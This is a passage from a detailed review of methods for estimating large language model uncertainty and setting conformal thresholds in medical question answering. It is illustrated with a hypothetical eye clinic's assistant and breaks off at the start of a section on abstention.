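The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In the usual two-step version, the model answers the question, then the system sends back the question and answer and asks for a certainty score from 0 to 100. In a variant called P(True), the system asks the model whether the answer is true and uses the probability it assigns to "True" as the score. If the model's provider doesn't reveal these probabilities, the system can ask several times and count the "True" replies.

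Stated confidence works with any chatbot and takes only one short extra run. Its main weakness is that the numbers are usually too high. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* warns that overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations, while underconfidence can make a system less useful and trusted. The number can also change for irrelevant reasons. Ren, Zhan and colleagues added reworded repetitions of one or two exchanges to doctor-patient conversations, which gave the model no new information. For individual cases, Llama 3.1's stated confidence varied about twice as much as the agreement between its answers and three times as much as its average token probability.

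### The first medical comparisons

A 2024 comparison, which Testoni and Calixto describe as closely related to their own, tested all three kinds of score on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Physicians graded answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Agreement among 15 sampled answers generally worked best. Across the models, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnosis and 0.56 to 0.75 for treatment. Treatment may be harder because several treatments can be acceptable, so a model's answers may vary without a serious error.

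The comparison also showed that results depend on how agreement is measured. One method turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. This ranked answers best, but nearly all the similarities were between 0.8 and 1, so a clinic could not read them as probabilities. Having GPT-4 count the matching answers gave a slightly worse ranking but much better calibration. Stated confidence was too high almost everywhere.

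Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024) obtained much weaker results for semantic entropy in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat on PubMedQA, MedQA and MedMCQA. With five samples per question, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.63. Farquhar and colleagues, whose six models included these two, found that it was stable at about 0.8 across model families and sizes.

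Five samples give a coarser score than ten, which may explain part of the gap. Another cause, according to Wu, Yu and Zhou, is that a model can confidently fabricate the same medical statement every time, which makes the entropy low. Their method, Two-phase Verification, is meant to expose such fabrications. The model explains its answer, writes questions that check the facts in the explanation, and answers them twice, once with the explanation and once without. Contradictions between the two sets of answers count as uncertainty. The average AUROC was still only 0.586, so neither approach would have been much use to a clinic with these models.

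### Ten models, eleven specialties

Testoni and Calixto tested more and newer models. They compared ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, including two medical models and two reasoning models. Of the 1,810 questions, 870 came from six common specialties (145 each) and 940 from five less common fields such as occupational therapy. They also used Llama 3.1 70B to sort the questions into six types: diagnosis, treatment, diagnostic test, definition, procedure and other.

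The test combined multiple choice with an open format, since the models wrote a full answer but also had to name one of four options. The software grouped the ten sampled answers by the chosen letter, so it could not group different doses together or separate identical ones. It also shuffled the options before each run, so that a model that tended to choose "C" would not appear consistent. Semantic entropy is easier to compute in this form than it would be for a patient's question, and the results probably overstate somewhat how well it would work there.

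Disagreement between sampled answers was the best of the four scores overall, ahead of two token-probability scores and stated confidence. It worked well for all the models except Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, both from 2023, whereas stated confidence was more reliable in the larger models. When Testoni and Calixto repeated the experiment at temperature 1 instead of 0.6, these two exceptions had AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.71, while the other eight models ranged from 0.78 to 0.90. The small Llama 3.2 3B, which had ranked first at the lower temperature, fell behind two much larger models, so its lead depended partly on the sampling settings.

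Medical training did not reliably improve the uncertainty scores. The medical model OpenBioLLM 70B did well in biomedical engineering but less well in cardiology and infectious diseases. Definition questions were the easiest type, and procedure questions were among the hardest. OpenBioLLM answered 72% of the procedure questions correctly, more than any other model, but on those questions its semantic entropy was the least useful for identifying wrong answers.

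Specialties differed widely even when a model was equally accurate in them. The table shows results for GPT-4.1, a proprietary 2025 model that Testoni and Calixto tested separately.

| Specialty | Accuracy | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychology | 94% | 0.95 |
| Cardiology | 89% | 0.90 |
| Occupational therapy | 89% | 0.88 |
| Paediatrics | 90% | 0.84 |
| Gastroenterology | 90% | 0.75 |
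| Clinical laboratory science | 93% | 0.71 |
| Speech-language pathology | 31% | 0.50 |

GPT-4.1 was about as accurate in gastroenterology as in cardiology, but its AUROC was 0.15 lower in gastroenterology. Some of this difference could be chance, because each specialty had only 145 questions. An accuracy of 90% leaves about 15 wrong answers, and clinical psychology had only six or seven. A clinic would need many more answers marked wrong to know how well the score works for eye disease.

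### Speech-language pathology

Semantic entropy failed most clearly in speech-language pathology, the treatment of speech and swallowing disorders, where the models were wrong most often. The ten open models answered between 27% and 35% of the 130 questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. GPT-4.1 and two smaller OpenAI models scored 31%, and their AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.54, so semantic entropy was close to useless for ranking answers.

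An AUROC near 0.5 can arise in two ways, with very different consequences for patients. The models may have been guessing, so their answers varied on every question and were right only by luck. Entropy would then be high throughout, and a fixed threshold would correctly withhold almost everything. Or the models may have repeated the same wrong answers, in which case entropy would be low and the threshold would let them through. The AUROC cannot distinguish these cases, and the published calibration errors do not help. For GPT-4.1, the reported average of ECE and Brier score is 0.016, but at 31% accuracy a score that cannot discriminate should have a Brier score of about 0.21 or more, which would make the average at least about 0.1.

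Errors in the answer key may be part of the explanation, along with lack of knowledge. GPT-4.1 answered about 90% of the questions in most other fields correctly, but here it did hardly better than a model with 3 billion parameters. Errors in the key would produce the same pattern, because a model that was consistently right would often be marked wrong. Someone would have to check the 130 answers by hand to find out.

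### When the patient has not said enough

In all these tests, the model received the whole case at once. Patients reveal their symptoms gradually, so Ren, Zhan and colleagues built a benchmark that imitates a consultation. Its 583 cases come from DDXPlus (synthetic patients), MediTOD (dialogues between doctors and patients) and MedQA (with the answer options removed). Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 had to give a diagnosis after the first sentence or exchange, then after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information.

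The benchmark compared 27 existing scores with a new one, MedConf. For each kind of score, the table gives the AUROC of the one that the researchers selected as the best. Token probabilities were not available for GPT-4.1.

| Cases and model | Token probabilities | Agreement | Stated confidence | MedConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, Llama 3.1 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| MediTOD, Llama 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
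| MedQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| DDXPlus, GPT-4.1 | – | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| MediTOD, GPT-4.1 | – | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1 | – | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Agreement between sampled answers usually outperforms stated confidence, but here it did so only on MedQA, the examination cases. This is probably because agreement does not reflect missing information. A patient who mentions only a fever could have flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model trained on far more text about flu may answer "flu" every time, which gives an entropy of 0 even though nobody could know the diagnosis yet.

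MedConf instead bases confidence on how well the patient's symptoms fit the diagnosis. Once the model has named a diagnosis, the system retrieves medical texts about it, and the model uses them to list the expected symptoms, marked by importance. The model then notes which of these the patient has reported, which are missing and which the patient's statements contradict, and gives a confidence score based on this list. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, the model suggested appendicitis, but with several decisive symptoms missing, its confidence was only 30 out of 100.

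The researchers also used the scores to control a simulated consultation, in which the system kept asking questions until its confidence passed a threshold. With average token probability, it stopped after about 5 utterances and was right in 24% of cases. With agreement between sampled answers, it stopped after 18 utterances and was right in 30%. Stated confidence and MedConf both reached 36% accuracy, but stated confidence took 25 utterances and MedConf took 18. These accuracies are low for any medical use, and the patients were simulated, but the comparison shows how an overconfident score can end a consultation too early.

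The benchmark also reports correlations of up to 0.99 between confidence and accuracy, but each is calculated from only six points, one for each amount of information. Accuracy rose steadily with the amount of information, so a score that only counted the patient's sentences would also have correlated strongly with accuracy.

### Consistent errors

The main objection to agreement scores is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. In the earlier example of the patient with glaucoma and severe asthma, the assistant might recommend timolol in all ten answers, because timolol usually comes next in such a text. The entropy would then be 0 even though the advice is dangerous.

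Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions of this type for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. Each suggests a familiar answer but includes a detail that rules it out. One describes a patient who takes a blood thinner, which brings a brain bleed to mind, but who has no brain. GPT-4o still considered a bleed possible. The questions require only basic medical knowledge, and about half include asking for more information as an option.

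The best models in the test, including o1 from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, answered 48% to 52% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 66% for five physicians. The researchers asked each model every question 15 times and measured its confidence by how often its answers agreed. By this measure, all the leading models were overconfident, and the smaller ones were more so.

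Two details of the method weaken this evidence somewhat. The researchers set the temperature to 0 where they could and varied only the patient's age, by up to ten days, which probably produced more agreement than ordinary sampling would. They also called DeepSeek-R1 "confidently incorrect" on 40% of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, but this label means only that at most 4 of its 15 answers to a question were right. The wrong answers could have been spread over several options, in which case the entropy would have been high.

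Similar failures occur outside medicine. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B repeatedly named the wrong film as the actor Walter Matthau's first. On school mathematics problems, the entropy of five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.53 for Llama 3 8B and 0.38 for Gemma. Taparia and colleagues attribute these low scores to confident but faulty reasoning, but they graded answers by word overlap with a reference answer, which is a questionable method for calculations.

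They also tried rewording the question instead of sampling repeatedly. On trivia questions, this raised Gemma's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76, perhaps because a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to one wording may answer another wording differently. But it lowered Llama 3 8B's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.71, and it did not help either model with mathematics. Rewording would not obviously help the patient with asthma either, since every version of her question still describes a typical case for timolol.

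### What agreement still catches

Agreement scores are still useful despite this objection, because some model errors vary from sample to sample. When ten answers give three different doses, at least two of the doses must be wrong, and the clinic has good reason to withhold the answer. But it cannot treat agreement as proof that an answer is right. Taparia and colleagues found errors on 17% of the trivia questions whose answers varied least under both resampling and rewording.

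A simple calculation shows how much consistent errors limit a detector. Suppose 60% of the wrong answers are confabulations, and all of them score higher than every right answer. The other 40% are consistent errors, whose scores are distributed exactly like those of right answers. The AUROC is then

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

This is close to the average for semantic entropy on the general datasets. But to catch 95% of the wrong answers, the detector must flag all the confabulations and 87.5% of the consistent errors, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.95. Because it can't tell consistent errors from right answers, it also flags 87.5% of the right answers. The clinic could catch the first 60% of errors while withholding few right answers, but to catch most of the rest it would have to withhold most of the right answers too.

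### Disagreement on OOD questions

Agreement scores can detect an OOD question only if it makes the model's answers vary. When a patient asks the eye clinic's assistant how to treat COVID-19, a model that learned about the disease in pretraining may give the same sound advice ten times, and low entropy is then appropriate. But an assistant that connects every symptom with the eyes could also give the same answer every time, and semantic entropy would miss both the unusual question and the bad answer.

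A model whose training data didn't cover the newly approved eye drop may make up a different dose on each run, which semantic entropy would detect. But if the drug's name resembles that of an older drug, the model may give the older drug's dose every time, and semantic entropy would miss the error. A typical but underspecified question, such as "Can I stop my drops now?", may also produce very different answers, so semantic entropy could flag it even though it is in-distribution.

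These scores do not depend on a reference set that can go out of date, which is an advantage when the questions change. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on hidden states became less accurate when its training questions came from a different dataset, while semantic entropy needs no training questions. The scores may still not perform equally well on new topics, as the uneven results across specialties show.

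### Computing cost

The best agreement scores are also among the most expensive to compute. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to calculate the entropy and an eleventh, at low temperature, as the answer to be marked. Grouping open answers adds more work, because the software compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, in both directions. This takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree and can take up to 90 if they all differ. A small specialised model can do the checking. The system can generate the ten answers in parallel, so the patient need not wait ten times as long, but the clinic still pays for all of them.

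Reasoning models need more compute for each sample because they write a long text before answering. Testoni and Calixto fitted a score to the length of that text and its signs of hesitation, which takes less compute than repeated sampling. The table compares this score with others on the six common specialties, for the two reasoning models.

| Score | Answers needed | AUROC, DeepSeek-R1-70B | AUROC, s1.1-32B |
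|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 1 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 1 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Features of the written reasoning | 1 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning features gave most of the benefit of sampling with a tenth of the computation. For s1.1, they were no better than the probability of the whole answer, which requires no fitting. The fitted score also does not carry over from one model to the other, because more occurrences of "wait" raised the predicted chance of an error for DeepSeek-R1 but lowered it for s1.1. A clinic would therefore have to refit the score for each new model, and could not use it at all if the supplier hid the reasoning.

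MedConf needs an intermediate amount of computation. It requires a search of medical texts and several further steps by the model, but no repeated sampling. Stated confidence needs the least computation of the options for a rented model that returns only text, with one short run per question.

Whichever score the clinic chooses, it also has to pay a clinician to grade a sample of the assistant's own answers before setting a threshold, because the share of wrong answers at a given entropy, such as 0.90, differs between models and specialties.

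## Conformal methods and their guarantees

A clinic that has chosen a score still needs a threshold. Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that limits one kind of error, and the limit applies to any score and any model. Depending on the method, that error is a false alarm, a set of answers that omits the right one, or a wrong answer that reaches a patient. All of these limits depend on exchangeability, the assumption that past and new cases could be shuffled without changing their joint distribution.

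### The conformal p-value

The eye clinic first sets aside some past eye questions as a calibration set and computes the suspicion score of each. For a new question, the conformal p-value is

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

Suppose the calibration set has 99 questions, and 3 of them score at least as high as a new question. The new question's p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. A clinic that flags every question with a p-value of 0.05 or less would flag this one.

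The threshold of 0.05 limits false alarms to 5%. If the new question is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its p-value is 0.05 or less only if it ranks among the five highest, which happens with probability 5/100. This limit depends only on ranks, so it holds for any score, whether a distance, a likelihood ratio or one that can't detect out-of-distribution questions. Ties can only raise the p-value, which makes false alarms rarer.

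With fewer calibration questions, the p-value can take fewer distinct values. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives a lower bound of ⌊β(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1) on the false-alarm rate at a threshold β, where n is the number of calibration questions. For n = 50 and β = 0.05, the bound is 2/51, or about 3.9%. With fewer than 19 calibration questions, the p-value cannot fall to 0.05, so a detector with that threshold never flags anything.

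The probability that a question with a p-value of 0.04 is in-domain also depends on how common OOD questions are, so it need not be 4%. The 5% limit applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over all the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn. With 99 questions, about nine in ten calibration sets would give an actual false-alarm rate between 2% and 9%, and the clinic cannot tell where its own set falls. With 999 questions, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

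All the clinic's p-values share one calibration set, so they are not independent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that this dependence makes Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, invalid for testing whether a batch contains any outliers.

### No limit on misses

A detector that assigned each question a random score would satisfy the 5% limit on false alarms but miss 95% of the OOD questions. The number of misses depends entirely on the score and on which OOD questions arrive.

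In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for small open models such as Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5. They computed several scores from the hidden states of one layer and set each threshold using only in-domain texts. On new film reviews from the reference source, the false-alarm rate was 5% to 6%. The table shows AUROC and the share of OOD texts flagged for two of the scores: the Mahalanobis distance and a linear classifier trained with some OOD texts.

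| Reference set | OOD texts | Linear classifier | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Texts for translation | 1.00, flags 100% | 1.00, flags 100% |
| Travel requests | Banking requests | 0.98, flags 94% | 0.99, flags 92% |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a test of inference | 0.75, flags 40% | 0.84, flags 0% |
| 38 kinds of banking request | 39 other kinds of banking request | 0.45, flags 4% | 0.70, flags 18% |

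In the third row, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.84 but flags nothing. This can happen if the sentence pairs score as more unusual than most newsgroup posts but less unusual than the top 5% of them. The last row most resembles near OOD in a clinic, and the linear classifier flags OOD requests in that row no more often than it would flag in-distribution ones.

### Dropout tolerance in two medical models

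Gupta and colleagues applied conformal p-values to EYE-LLaMA and MentaLLaMA, using their neuron-switching score. This score is 1 minus the dropout tolerance, which is the smallest fraction of a layer's neurons whose removal changes the answer.

They computed the score at layers 7, 15 and 22, near the beginning, middle and end of the network, which gave three p-values for each question. The p-values are not independent, because they come from the same question and model. Averaging them and doubling the result preserves the false-alarm limit no matter how they depend on each other. For example, p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 average 0.04 and give a merged value of 0.08, so a 5% threshold would not flag the question.

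Each of the five runs used a random 20% of the in-domain questions for calibration and the rest for testing. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Detector | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| p-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| p-value, layer 15 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
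| p-value, layer 22 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Merged p-value | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The merged p-value performs best in every column. It also worked when each model's in-domain data served as OOD data for the other, with AUROCs of 0.82 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.93 for MentaLLaMA. The merging rule mattered for EYE-LLaMA. On COVID-QA, multiplying the smallest p-value by three, another valid rule, gave an AUROC of only 0.67.

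Gupta and colleagues compared only variants of their own method. They did not test perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance or semantic entropy on the same questions, so their results don't show whether switching off neurons is worth the fifteen or more extra runs. MentaLLaMA's reference set comes largely from social media, so a much simpler score might also have separated it from questions written by experts. On MedMCQA, the multiple-choice format may also have made this separation easier.

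GPT-4o-mini judges whether an answer has changed. Its mistakes do not break the false-alarm limit, because they affect calibration questions and new ones alike, but they can make the score less useful. DeBERTa, a small language model often used to compare meanings, did poorly as a judge because it had trouble with medical terms. Llama 3 8B did about as well as the GPT-4o judge in one test (0.79 against 0.77), so a clinic could run the judge on its own machines and keep its patients' questions there.

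Between the first two rows of the table, AUROC for EYE-LLaMA on COVID-QA rises from 0.53 to 0.77 when scores are converted to p-values. Gupta and colleagues do not explain this increase, which is puzzling because AUROC depends only on how the examples are ranked, and the conversion should barely change that ranking. With a fixed calibration set, a higher score can never receive a higher p-value, so the conversion may turn some neighbouring ranks into ties but cannot reverse the order of any pair.

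Ties may contribute to the discrepancy. Switching off neurons in steps of five, up to thirty, allows only about six different scores, so many pairs are tied, and two calculations that handle ties differently could disagree widely. Missing scores are another possible cause, since about 9% of the eye questions had no score at layer 7 because the answer never changed. Handling these questions differently could shift the AUROC by at most 0.09, which is too little to explain the discrepancy unless many COVID-19 questions also had no score. The merged result of 0.83 relies partly on the same layer, so it also needs checking.

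Having so few possible scores also limits how low a p-value can go. If 20% of the eye questions changed their answer at the first step, the smallest p-value from that layer would be about 0.20, so that layer alone could never produce a flag at a 5% threshold.

Gupta and colleagues tested thresholds up to 0.5. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit at every threshold for EYE-LLaMA, but exceeded it at the higher thresholds for MentaLLaMA. They suggest that the calibration data did not represent the training distribution well enough. But a random split should make calibration and test questions exchangeable, so there may be another cause. The published algorithm uses the average of the three p-values without doubling it. If the experiments did the same, the false-alarm rate could be as much as twice the threshold. A clinic would probably use a threshold of 0.1 or less, where the limit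 held for both models.

### Prediction sets

A conformal prediction set limits a different error, leaving out the right answer. When a question has a fixed list of options, the system returns every option that it cannot rule out. The share of cases in which the set contains the right answer is the conformal coverage, and the set size is the number of options returned. Testoni and Calixto used the following procedure with a target of 90%:

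1. The model answers each calibration question 20 times. The question's score is 1 minus the share of runs that chose the right option, so 17 right answers out of 20 give 0.15.
2. The threshold is the score that 90% of the calibration questions do not exceed.
3. For a new question, the model again answers 20 times. Each option's score is 1 minus its share of the runs, and the set contains every option whose score does not exceed the threshold.

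If the threshold is 0.65, an option must appear in at least 7 of the 20 runs to enter the set. The same argument about ranks gives the guarantee that the set includes the right option about 90% of the time, because under exchangeability that option's score on a new question is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores.

Testoni and Calixto tested three models with 70 billion parameters on the 870 questions from common specialties. The last column shows the accuracy of the option that each model chose most often.

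| Model | Conformal coverage | Average set size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 82.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 89.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 79.9% |

Conformal coverage means little without the set size, because always returning all four options would give 100% coverage. OpenBioLLM was the least accurate of the three models and reached the target coverage by returning larger sets.

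Llama 3.1 missed the target by 4.5 percentage points, too large a gap to be chance with this many questions. Testoni and Calixto attribute the gap to overconfidence and poor generalization from the calibration data to the test data. Overconfidence alone should not cause it, because an overconfident model also gets high scores on the calibration questions it answers wrongly, and those scores raise the threshold. The calibration questions came from the dataset's validation split, so they may have differed from the test questions in a way that affected this model.

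The 90% coverage target is also an average over specialties. OpenBioLLM met it overall, but its coverage was 86.2% in infectious diseases and 92.4% in cardiology. An infectious diseases department that relied on the overall figure would overestimate how often the prediction set contains the right answer.

Patients' questions rarely come with a list of options, so the system has to build the prediction set from sampled answers, which may not include the right one. Even with four options, Llama 3.1 never picked the right one in 20 runs on 4.6% of the questions. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of calibration questions with no acceptable sampled answer to derive the lowest error rate that the calibration set can support. A clinic that demands a lower rate would need more sampled answers per question or a better model.

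A clinician might find a set of two diagnoses useful, but a patient who receives two different doses cannot safely act on either. The clinic could instead answer only when the set contains a single option, but the 90% guarantee applies to all questions together, so the error rate among single-option questions could still exceed 10%. The medical benchmark MedAbstain also uses conformal sets to study abstention.

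### Limiting errors among released answers

For a system that either gives one answer or withholds it, the clinic wants to know how many of the released answers are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a rule that limits this share to a level α with confidence 1 − δ. It works with any suspicion score:

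1. The developer runs the assistant on a calibration set of questions, scores each answer, and marks it right or wrong.
2. Before looking at the results, the developer fixes a list of K candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, the developer counts how many calibration answers the system would release and how many of these are wrong.
4. From these counts, the developer computes an upper confidence limit for the true error rate, using a confidence level of 1 − δ/K.
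5. The developer chooses the highest threshold whose upper limit is no more than α. If no candidate qualifies, the target is unattainable with this model and score.

Suppose the eye clinic wants at most 10% of released answers to be wrong, with 95% confidence. At one candidate threshold, the system would release 200 calibration answers, of which 12 (6%) are wrong. If this were the only candidate, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) binomial upper limit would be about 9.5%, so the threshold would qualify. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula, gives 0.06 + √(ln 20 / 400), or about 14.7%, so the threshold would fail. With 20 candidates, the error probability allowed for each, δ/K, is 0.0025, and even the exact limit rises to about 12%. The clinic would then need more marked answers or a stricter threshold.

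Dividing by K is necessary because a developer who tries many thresholds is likely to find one that looks good by luck. If each of the K upper limits has a probability of at most δ/K of being too low, the probability that any of them is too low is at most δ.

Dong and Shinnou tested the rule on general-knowledge questions, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. The table shows results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with a 10% limit and the exact upper limits. All figures are averages over 100 random splits.

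| Model | Errors if it answers everything | Answer rate | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.8% | 87% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 61% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 34.7% | 13% | 7.1% |

The rule kept the error rate below the limit for all three models, but for Vicuna 13B this required withholding most answers. For the smaller Vicuna 7B, the rule found no suitable threshold in 66 of the 100 splits.

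The experiments use a looser rule than the theorem does. They treat every calibration score as a candidate threshold and use the full δ for each instead of dividing it. Dong and Shinnou justify this with fixed-sequence testing, which checks thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues past failures and keeps the last threshold that passes. The good results therefore support the method in practice, but the proof does not cover the rule that produced them.

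Results are also less reassuring when the rule barely finds a threshold. With a 5% limit, it found one for Vicuna 13B in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average error rate in those splits was 5.5%. This is consistent with the theorem, because the confidence level applies to all splits, including those in which the system releases nothing. A clinic whose calibration data barely support the target should therefore be less than 1 − δ confident of meeting it.

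An answer counts as wrong here if the correctness function marks it wrong. If the clinic grades its calibration answers by word overlap, the guarantee limits answers with poor overlap, not medical errors.

### When the questions or the settings change

All these guarantees are averages over the mix of cases in the calibration set. Suppose the eye clinic calibrates prediction sets on questions of which 80% concern eyes and 20% general medicine. Conformal coverage is 95% for the eye questions and 70% for the others, so the average meets the target exactly:

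0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

In winter, half of the questions concern general medicine:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The share of prediction sets that leave out the right answer has risen from 10% to 17.5%, even though the model and its performance on each kind of question have not changed.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested larger changes of this kind. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs for each of 16 open models. Coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models.

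Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. An embedding model turns each question into a list of 384 numbers. A classifier then learns to tell calibration questions from new ones, and its output is used to estimate how much more or less common each kind of question has become. In the winter example, the correct weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an eye question and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for any other question. The threshold is the score at or below which 90% of the total weight falls, after a small addition that makes the prediction sets slightly larger.

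Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. Its effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If the winter example had 100 calibration questions, they would be worth

(80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5)² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 64

questions. With a more extreme change, a few calibration questions would carry most of the weight, and the sets would grow.

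In the tests, weighting raised the median conformal coverage of every model and helped most where the standard method had failed worst. It made the sets only modestly larger, but some pairs still fell below 90%. Lin, Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on conformal coverage, but it includes a term for how much the scores of similar questions differ between the old and new domains. The clinic cannot compute that term without marked answers from the new domain. The clinic also needs a batch of new questions before it can estimate the weights, so the first patients with COVID-19 would not benefit. If a question about a new drug looks like the old ones but is harder for the model, weighting by similarity will not correct the threshold.

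Exchangeability can also fail when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed only the temperature and the numerical precision of the weights, which operators often reduce to save memory. They tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with a coverage target of 90%. Coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration and testing used the same settings. When the settings differed, it averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% for the worst combination.

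Changing the temperature can have this effect because it changes the probabilities without changing their order. The logits 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give three options probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at a temperature of 1. If the set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.20, it contains the first two. At a temperature of 0.5, the second option's probability falls to about 0.12, so the set excludes it even if it is the right answer.

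The experiment varied the temperature from 0.5 to 2, a wider range than most suppliers would use. The effect differed between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too large. Still, a clinic that rents its model may not know when the supplier changes such settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser suggest calibrating under every plausible configuration and using the highest threshold. This restores the guarantee for all the configurations tested, but it makes the sets larger and requires the clinic to control the settings during calibration.

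### Exchangeability as an assumption and as a hypothesis

Conformal guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so they seem badly suited to OOD detection, which looks for cases that do not. This is a real problem for prediction sets and released answers. When questions about COVID-19 start to arrive at the eye clinic, its 90% target and 10% error limit are no longer guaranteed, just when the clinic most needs to know how reliable its assistant is.

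Conformal p-values are defensible because a statistical test looks for evidence against a null hypothesis. In *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024), the null hypothesis is that the new case comes from the same distribution as the reference data. This hypothesis is false for the COVID-19 question, so a low p-value is the right result. The limit on false alarms applies only to in-domain questions. If 300 of 1,000 questions in one week are about COVID-19, the clinic can still expect at most about 35 false alarms among the other 700, on average.

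This defence requires the eye questions to remain exchangeable with the calibration set. In an experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5 14B paraphrased 500 banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. A Mahalanobis distance detector, with a threshold meant to limit false alarms to about 5%, flagged nearly all the paraphrases. This did not violate the guarantee, which covers only requests exchangeable with the calibration set, because the paraphrases came from a different source. If patients began dictating their questions instead of typing them, the detector might flag those questions in the same way, and the limit on false alarms would not protect them.

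A question about the newly approved eye drop may still receive an ordinary score, so a high p-value does not establish that a question is in-domain.

Wang, Wang and colleagues try to use the test to protect prediction sets. Their system computes a p-value from the entropy of the model's answers, declines the question if the p-value is low, and otherwise builds a prediction set. Declining questions on which the model is unusually uncertain should reduce the number of sets without the right answer. But the questions that pass may not be exchangeable with the calibration set. If the model is confidently wrong about a new topic, its entropy is low and the p-value is high, so the system returns a misleading set.

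Testing many questions together can reveal changes that are hard to see in any single one. Li, Wang and colleagues choose in advance a rate r that is higher than the false-alarm limit ε, and keep a running product that starts at 1. They multiply it by r/ε for each flagged question and by (1 − r)/(1 − ε) for each unflagged one. If the flagging rate never exceeds ε, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the clinic checks it.

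With ε = 5% and r = 20%, each flag multiplies the product by 4, and each unflagged question multiplies it by about 0.84. After 40 questions with the expected 2 flags, the product is about 0.02. With 8 flags, it is about 270, which is strong evidence that the questions have changed. A small calibration set weakens this conclusion because the detector's actual false-alarm rate may be above 5%.

In the hardest banking test, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 18% of the individual OOD requests, but the product reached the alarm level in 76% of the test sequences. In sequences of ordinary film reviews, it reached that level in about 1%. The product does not show which questions are OOD or whether their answers are wrong, so after an alarm the clinic would have to mark a new sample of answers and recalibrate.

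## Withholding the answer: abstention, scope limits and retrieval

A threshold determines which answers a system withholds, but a patient whose answer is withheld still needs a response. "I can't answer that" is a poor reply to someone who has suddenly lost the sight in one eye and should go straight to an emergency department. The eye clinic can withhold an answer in several ways, most of which also work without a detector.

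| Method | In the eye clinic | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit option to abstain | The model can reply "I don't know" | The model rarely uses the option |
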